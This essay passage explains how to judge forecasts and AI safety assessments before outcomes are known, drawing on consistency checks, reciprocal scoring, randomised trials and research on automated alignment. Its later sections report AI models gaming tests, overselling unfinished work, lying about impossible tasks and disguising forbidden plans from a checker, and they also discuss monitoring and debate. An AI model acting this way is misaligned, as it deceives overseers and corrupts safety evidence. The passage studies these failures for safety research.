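The board can spot some mistakes before the outcome is known. Suppose the foundation's system gives a 30% chance that A will lead to an approved drug by 2046 and, in a separate conversation, a 20% chance that a drug from A will enter human trials by then. A drug must go through human trials before approval, so approval cannot be more likely than entering trials. At least one of the estimates must be wrong by five percentage points or more, although the board cannot tell which.

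Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They look for a relation between questions that forces a relation between the true answers, and then search for cases in which the model's answers break it. They applied four such rules to forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- **Negation.** The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to one.
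- **Paraphrase.** Rewording a question must not change the answer.
- **Order.** Some quantities can only move one way, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest.
- **Bayes' rule.** For any two events, $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, because both sides are the probability that both happen.

The table shows how often the answers strongly violated each rule. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together.

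| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Order | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The measure for Bayes' rule is a square root, so a difference of only 0.04 between the two sides counts as a strong violation, compared with 0.2 for negation. Both models are old, and newer ones may do much better. Even so, the last column shows that the instruction nearly eliminated violations of the rule it targeted but did not improve the other two, which got slightly worse if anything. A developer who trains a model to pass a known list of checks may therefore get a model that passes them but is no more coherent elsewhere.

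Consistency checks can find errors in systems that no person can match. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored chess positions without pawns, which does not affect who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player, usually gave both versions nearly the same evaluation, but in about one position in a thousand the evaluation shifted by more than half a point on a scale from −1 to 1.

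Passing the consistency checks is weak evidence that a forecast is right. A system that answers 50% to every question satisfies negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule. A more persuasive system could consistently overstate A's prospects by giving a 90% chance of human trials and a 60% chance of approval. If the board pointed out the inconsistency in the original system's estimates, the system could fix it by raising the chance of trials to 40% or by lowering the chance of approval to 10%. Both repairs satisfy the rule, but they have very different implications for the investment. If evaluators preferred optimistic reports, training would favour the first repair.

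Fluri and colleagues mention another limit, which is that a forecast can change the outcome it describes. If the foundation's board funds A because the system's forecast is favorable, the money itself makes A more likely to succeed.

### Scoring forecasters against their peers

Panels of forecasters offer a way to score answers when the outcome will never be known. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organisers divide forecasters with good track records into two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the closer the prediction is. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might produce honest work. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully does best by doing the same, because the truth is the answer both teams are most likely to reach.

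Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on an answer other than the truth. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They might all model the problem carefully and answer 500 million, do a quick search and answer 100 million, or make no effort and answer zero. Each outcome is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number, only the careful answer remains stable.

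Forecasters may also hold back what only they know. Someone who has read an untranslated article has no reason to use it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 team members has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the probability that none of them finds it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that was not accountable for accuracy. A second study asked superforecasters how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The forecasts converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues consider sound even in hindsight,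 but nobody can score that ranking against the truth. In a later paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that the method would be worth using even if its benefits were modest and reached only one to five years ahead.

Of the three substitutes for waiting, this is the only one that applies directly to the ranking of A above B. AI systems would make it easier to run, but it works least well with them. Two teams of copies of one model would predict each other almost perfectly, whatever mistakes they shared, and even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Training on such a score would reward a model for being predictable to other models. At best, the method reveals what the forecasters already know, and today's evidence may not be enough to rank the two approaches.

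### What would have happened otherwise

Good advice depends on knowing what difference a choice will make, which an accurate forecast of what will happen does not automatically show. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. A government is more likely to impose one when an epidemic is severe, so an accurate forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that mandates save lives.

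Accurate forecasts can be misleading. Suppose, for example, severe and mild epidemics are equally likely and a mandate always reduces deaths by a fifth.

| Epidemic | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Chance of a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500,000 | 400,000 | 80% |
| Mild | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20% |

If there is a mandate, the epidemic has an 80% chance of being severe, and the expected number of deaths is 336,000. Without a mandate, the chance is 20% and the expected number is 180,000. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who read the difference as the effect of the policy would wrongly conclude that mandates nearly double deaths.

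Randomisation removes this distortion. If a coin flip decided where to impose mandates, severe epidemics would be equally common with and without them, and the averages would be 240,000 with mandates and 300,000 without. Nobody observes the same epidemic both ways, but the group without the mandate can stand in for what would have happened to the other group because only chance separated them.

The same method can test an adviser. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly assigned owners to receive either access to a GPT-4-based business mentor over WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Access to the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand gained 15% to 20%, depending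 on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did 8% to 10% worse.

Both groups used the mentor, so a developer who looked only at how often people asked for advice would have missed the harm. Opinions formed before the outcome was known could have been just as misleading, as with the shopping adviser. The conversations suggest that struggling owners asked about harder problems, but this analysis was exploratory. The trial shows that some people were worse off with the advice, but not that the mentor misreported anything or that training had favoured persuasive advice over good advice.

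This is early evidence from a 2023 model, and a newer one might help both groups or harm different people. The study design can be reused with newer models because it does not require anyone to judge the advice. It needs many similar decision-makers and an outcome that arrives soon, and the Kenyan businesses provided both. Even then, it measures only the average effect of having the adviser, not whether a particular shopkeeper was right to follow a particular suggestion.

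Many strategic decisions have no such group. We cannot observe the same country both entering a war and staying out of it, or the same company both merging with its largest rival and remaining independent. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole economy, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. Historians and economists can look for similar cases, but the countries and companies that chose differently usually had reasons to do so, which creates the same problem as with the mask mandates.

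The foundation could divide some of its money into a hundred small grants and draw lots to decide which laboratories pursue A and which pursue B. After a few years it would know which approach had produced more early results per grant. It could also randomly choose which programme officers see the AI system's recommendations, and compare their projects with those of the other officers. Neither experiment would show what happens when a foundation commits to one approach for twenty years, because a concentrated programme can build laboratories and train specialists that a hundred small grants cannot. The board makes that commitment only once, and has to make it before the results are in.

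## Safety assessments of the next AI system written by AI

An AI company also has to decide whether to release a new system before it sees the outcome. It can test the system first, but it learns how the system behaves with real responsibility only by giving it some. The company therefore bases its decision on a *safety assessment*, a reasoned estimate of how likely the system is to behave dangerously. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company had found "very low alignment risk" in a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, and nothing newly concerning in Opus 5.

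No single event can confirm an assessment that an AI system is safe, because a dangerous system may also behave well for years. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month. A year without a disaster should lower the company's estimate only to about 9%. If the assessment is wrong, the company may find out only when a disaster happens.

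### How careful research could approve a dangerous system

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan to have each generation of AI agents do *alignment* research on the next. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Agent 0 helps people gather evidence about whether Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work each time. Proponents hope each agent will be only slightly less capable than the one it studies, and so still capable enough to do the research.

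Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the research may contain serious errors that nobody notices, so that a dangerous system gets a favourable assessment even though no agent aimed for that result. An agent *schemes* if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, but they assume that Agent 0 does not scheme. They also leave aside the possibility that the researchers fail to make Agent 1 safe and know it.

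Researchers cannot safely put a system in a position to do great harm and wait to see whether it does, so they have to rely on proxies. They might ask the system test questions about honesty, try a safety method on a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave, or use simple classifiers to read the system's internal activations. Someone then has to judge how much the results show about how the system will behave in real use. Work on making AI more capable is easier to check, since researchers can usually train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up.

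Work that looks routine can require similar judgements. An agent that searches a new system for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what scenario to build and how to interpret the system's response. People may never review these choices individually, although together they determine whether the experiment's results are meaningful.

Training adds a second problem, because it rewards research that reviewers approve of. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 74 in all. After the developer trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, it makes only 8 obvious errors but still makes all 20 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about 9 errors. The number they miss has fallen only from 26 to about 19, but the number they catch has fallen by almost 90%, so a company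 that measured progress by errors caught would greatly overestimate the improvement.

The result would be worse if training also rewarded new subtle errors because they convince the reviewers. That would be deception in the broad sense, even if the agent did not intend to mislead.

People also write papers to please reviewers, and their papers contain errors too. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find, partly because agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more papers than people have time to review carefully, and may eventually use arguments that no person can follow. If agents also design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure affects every study that tries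 to improve results on it.

This risk is theoretical, and nobody has observed a whole research programme fail in this way. Its severity depends on how many subtle errors training creates or fails to remove, which is hard to measure because reviewers miss them.

### Ten favourable studies

Even if every study is sound, people can combine the results wrongly. Similar agents tend to share assumptions, methods and training data, so their studies are correlated checks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on one theory of why AI assistants behave like humans.

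Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a study of it comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the probability of ten favourable results is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ for a safe system and $0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$ for a dangerous one. After ten favourable results, the probability that the system is dangerous is about 0.002%.

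Now suppose that there is a probability $e = 0.2$ that an assumption behind all the studies is false, and that in this case every study comes out favourable whatever the system is like. After $n$ favourable results the risk is

$$\frac{e + (1-e)\,0.3^n}{\bigl(e + (1-e)\,0.3^n\bigr) + \bigl(e + (1-e)\,0.9^n\bigr)}.$$

| Favourable results in a row | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 20% chance of a false shared assumption |
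|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 29% |
| 20 | Less than one in a billion | 40% |

With the shared assumption, the risk after ten favourable studies is about 29%, which is higher than after three and more than ten thousand times the estimate for independent studies. Even a safe system should produce an unfavourable result occasionally, so a long run of favourable results suggests that the studies cannot detect danger. After ten, the probability that the assumption is false has risen from 20% to 59%. If it is false, the studies provide no information about the risk, which remains 50%, and this accounts for the overall 29%.

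If a safe system always passed, the increase would disappear and the risk would level off at about 17%, however many studies the agents added. To bring the risk after ten studies down to 1% in the original example, the company would need to be more than 99.6% sure that the shared assumption is true.

An eleventh study that was equally accurate but did not rely on the assumption would lower the risk from 29% to 12% if its result were favourable. Ten more studies that did rely on the assumption would raise the risk to 40%.

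It may be hard to find out which studies depend on each other. The earlier formula for correlated judges uses correlations between pairs, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group can be linked even if no pair is. Suppose each of three papers has an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Knowing whether one paper is wrong doesn't change the odds that any other given paper is wrong. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if they were independent.

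The links can also change as systems improve. Many studies might assume that a system cannot manipulate its own training. Once a system learns to do that, all of those studies become unreliable at once, although each may have been reasonable when the agents wrote it.

### When experience corrects the error too late

Other sciences have recovered from long periods of bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Researchers correct errors less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively.

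Bowkis and colleagues fear that only deployment can conclusively test a safety assessment. If a favourable assessment is wrong, the company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. In their plan, that system would also study its successor. If each assessment independently had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such approval over ten generations would be about 40%.

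The first sign of a wrong assessment may be an alarming but limited incident, which gives the company a chance to improve its tests before a catastrophe. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It then added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

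The incidents are direct evidence that a real assessment can miss a serious problem and that people can learn from a miss. How much they can rely on learning this way depends on whether small failures come before large ones. A system that misbehaves whenever it gets stuck on a task will probably give early warnings, but one that misbehaves only when the opportunity is large enough may give none. New tests also mainly cover failures that people already know about.

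### Overselling and impossible tasks

Current models already show some of the behaviour that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports that AI systems barely seem to try on very hard-to-check tasks, and that they oversell what they have done. He once asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it had not.

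In another case, he wanted questions that could be answered only in several steps, but the model wrote questions that already contained the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some examples, it showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. It pointed out the flaw immediately once he asked whether there were any issues.

These answers suggest that the model could recognise the problem but did not mention it until someone asked. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. He suspects that training rewarded work for looking complete on tasks that graders could not check well. If he is right, training favoured deception, but his observations cannot show what happened during training, and some of the failures may reflect only a lack of skill.

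Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. They judged simple cases reasonably well, but a persuasive write-up sometimes convinced them that the first copy had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even after he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewers' scores were sometimes a poor measure of progress. He estimates that checks designed for the particular problem solved about 80% of one difficulty and about 50% of another.

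These are one researcher's observations, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt says he often gives models unusual and very difficult tasks, so he expects to see more of this behaviour than most users do. In April 2026 he thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems on comparable tasks would become much less important within a year. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that experts often disagree about and no program can verify, a description that generally fits safety assessments.

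Coding tasks with no honest solution are a cleaner test, because any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The GPT-5.5 result comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and found a rate of 7% for the older GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT-5.5 figures are not comparable, because the first measures attempts to cheat and the second measures false reports.

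In their summaries of Anthropic's system cards, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* and a set of notes called *Reward Hacking* also give the rates when the model was instructed not to cheat.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so each may come from 40 attempts. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% could easily be chance, but the fall from 45% to 12.5% is unlikely to be. That fall suggests that Opus 4.7 can often tell what counts as cheating and cheats anyway unless told not to. Impossible tasks are rare in ordinary use, so we can't infer from these rates how often the model cheats there.

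Newer models have not clearly solved the wider problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. This differs from lying about an impossible task, but a user who reads only the final report can miss either failure.

### Starting with research that people can check

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He classifies research by how people can evaluate it. Experiments can test some kinds, and formal methods such as proofs can check others. He calls the rest *conceptual research*. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, even though it took conceptual thinking, because experiments and mathematics could test it.

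Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems that match the best human safety researchers without a major conceptual advance that experiments cannot test. If he is right, people could supervise the early work fairly well and then use the resulting systems on the harder questions. He also expects companies to get better at evaluating AI research that resembles ordinary science, because they want to automate biology and computer science too. He concedes that safety research resembling philosophy or forecasting is harder to evaluate, and that people have a worse record with it.

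In a discussion of the essay, a critic objected that ordinary experiments also depend on conceptual work. Suppose one experiment finds that nerve cells reabsorb a signalling chemical in about 1 millisecond, and another finds about 10. Repeating the experiments would give the same two numbers. The first may instead have measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replied that once an AI system proposes this explanation, people can probably find a way to test it.

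The critic then pointed out that people can usually check an AI system's claim that an analysis has a gap, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that, unless the system deliberately withholds what it knows, other sciences face much the same difficulty. But a favourable safety assessment depends heavily on the claim that nothing important is missing. A chemist who overlooks a better catalyst still has one that works, whereas a safety researcher who overlooks one way for a system to be dangerous may approve a dangerous system.

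### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published some evidence about the kind of research that Carlsmith would start with. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they tested AI agents on ten safety problems that benchmarks can score, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty, using three to five benchmarks for each.

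Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same steps:

1. It read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before it saw any result, so that it could not adjust the description afterwards.
3. A second AI model checked the code against the rules. The agent could not use benchmark data, for example, or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
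4. The agent trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result.

The score measured how much of the distance to perfection the method had covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the geometric mean is 30%, while the arithmetic mean is 50%. If it fails to improve even one benchmark, the overall score is zero.

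Anthropic reports that the best methods in its study closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The treated models did better in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

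Twenty-eight safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' best method was picked from about 150 scored attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, luck would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

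In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its normal alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This resembles the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which a weaker agent works on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent test.

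The improvements may also have done harm that the safeguards missed. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but all ten winning methods lowered the score on a test of how well models follow instructions. Each drop was small enough to be chance, though the probability of ten drops out of ten by chance alone would be about 0.1%. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the ten failures involved only five models and some comparisons shared a starting score. Even so, the ten drops together are stronger evidence of harm than any one of them. Chen and colleagues report the drops and say that their check rules out only a collapse in general abilities.

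### Cheating by the automated researchers

A monitor read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent retrained an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In ten, an agent created training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the model that checked the proposals would miss it. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

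The disguised plans are evidence of deliberate deception. One agent noted that its training data did exactly what a benchmark for flattery does, then planned to hide the similarity by defending the data to the checker as "a generic pressure pattern". There were only eight such attempts, about one in 200, and none produced a top-three method for any failure.

The count depends on agents writing down such plans. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's intentions still tend to appear in its reasoning, but it warns that this may not hold for future models. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 50,000 characters long, the model succeeded only 0.2% of the time. A model that can rarely control its reasoning on request might also struggle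 to hide a plan there.

### Whether success on benchmarks transfers

Chen and colleagues show that agents can do useful safety research when success is measurable. They warn, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the results may not extend to open-ended research that people cannot supervise reliably. How far the results extend depends on how the later tests differed from the benchmarks the agents worked on.

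Each later test measured the same failure in a different way. The test for power seeking used new games from the same collection, and the test for inventing unsupported facts used a different dataset. Methods transferred to these tests only when agents had worked on more than one benchmark. This does not show that a method for ten known failures would also reduce one that nobody has thought of. It might even make that failure worse, because training against one failure can worsen another. Researchers could get some evidence by hiding an entire failure from the agents and measuring it only at the end.

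The agents also had only to raise a score, not write a safety assessment, and a separate program showed them whether they had succeeded. Whoever decides whether the improved model is safe enough to release has to estimate how likely it is to have a dangerous flaw that the benchmarks do not cover, and no benchmark gives the correct value.

### Training on tasks with known answers

Developers could train agents on checkable tasks and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that cannot be checked. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is behaving honestly could train it to predict how models will score on existing honesty tests. Those predictions are easy to grade, and an agent that makes them well may have learned a lot about what leads models to be dishonest.

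Bowkis and colleagues object that the agent learns only what the existing tests measure. If those tests overlook some kind of dishonesty, an agent can predict every score correctly without learning to detect that kind. To find out whether the skill has carried over, people would have to grade the agent's own experiments, and they used a substitute because they cannot do this reliably.

Current models write well, although no simple program can grade good writing. Some people take this as a sign that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will solve the problem by itself. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers can train models on it directly. The example therefore does not show that skills carry over to hard-to-check tasks.

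They suggest two ways to study the question. The first, which is close to Cotra's proposal from the first section, tests whether a supervision method brings non-experts closer to the experts' answers. In the second, the agent receives the records of a finished research project too recent to be in its training data and continues the work from there. The researchers can then compare its conclusions with the known result.

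Both would provide better evidence than exists now. But finished projects with clear results cover only questions that somebody could resolve, so an agent might do well on them and still fail on questions that have stayed open because no experiment settles them. Better theories of how training generalises might eventually let developers predict such failures.

### Debate between AI systems

Another approach is to make the evaluators' judgement more reliable. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), *scalable oversight* is research on aligning AI systems that are smarter than people. One of its best-known methods is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the UK institute's paper, proposed with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018.

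In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Suppose the first presents a 200-page case that a new system is safe. The second attacks the weakest step it can find, perhaps the claim that the new system cannot tell a test from real use. The first supports this claim with several smaller ones, and the second attacks one of those. They continue until they reach a question that a person can answer. The judge does not have to understand all 200 pages, because the opponent has already searched them for flaws. If false cases always contain a step that an opponent can expose, training on the judge's decisions will favour true ones.

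Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the small questions may not be easy. The debate could end with a question on which experts may disagree, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about the new system. Breaking the problem up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of safety research.

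The second objection is that debate can miss mistakes in how evidence is combined. Debate works most naturally for a deductive argument, in which one false step defeats the conclusion. A safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another. In the example of the ten studies, an opponent could examine each study separately and find nothing wrong, because the mistake would be in treating the studies as independent.

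A good opponent could attack the shared assumption directly, which would be an advantage of debate. The judge would then have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false, and the result depends heavily on that estimate.

| Judge's estimate that the shared assumption is false | Risk after ten favourable studies |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 29% |

Two sensible judges could easily disagree about whether the right estimate is 1% or 20%. If both debaters learned an assumption from the same training data, they may both fail to mention it.

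Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems already have methods for mapping such connections. In a *Bayesian belief network*, they record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions and calculate the combined probability. This would prevent the mistake in the example if the network included the shared assumption and gave it a reasonable probability, but it would not reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed.

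Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of evidence. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score. People could then examine the few studies carefully and would have fewer connections to track. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, so if all of that research rests on a false assumption, the condensed version probably will too. Reviewers who do not share the assumption would have more time to notice it.
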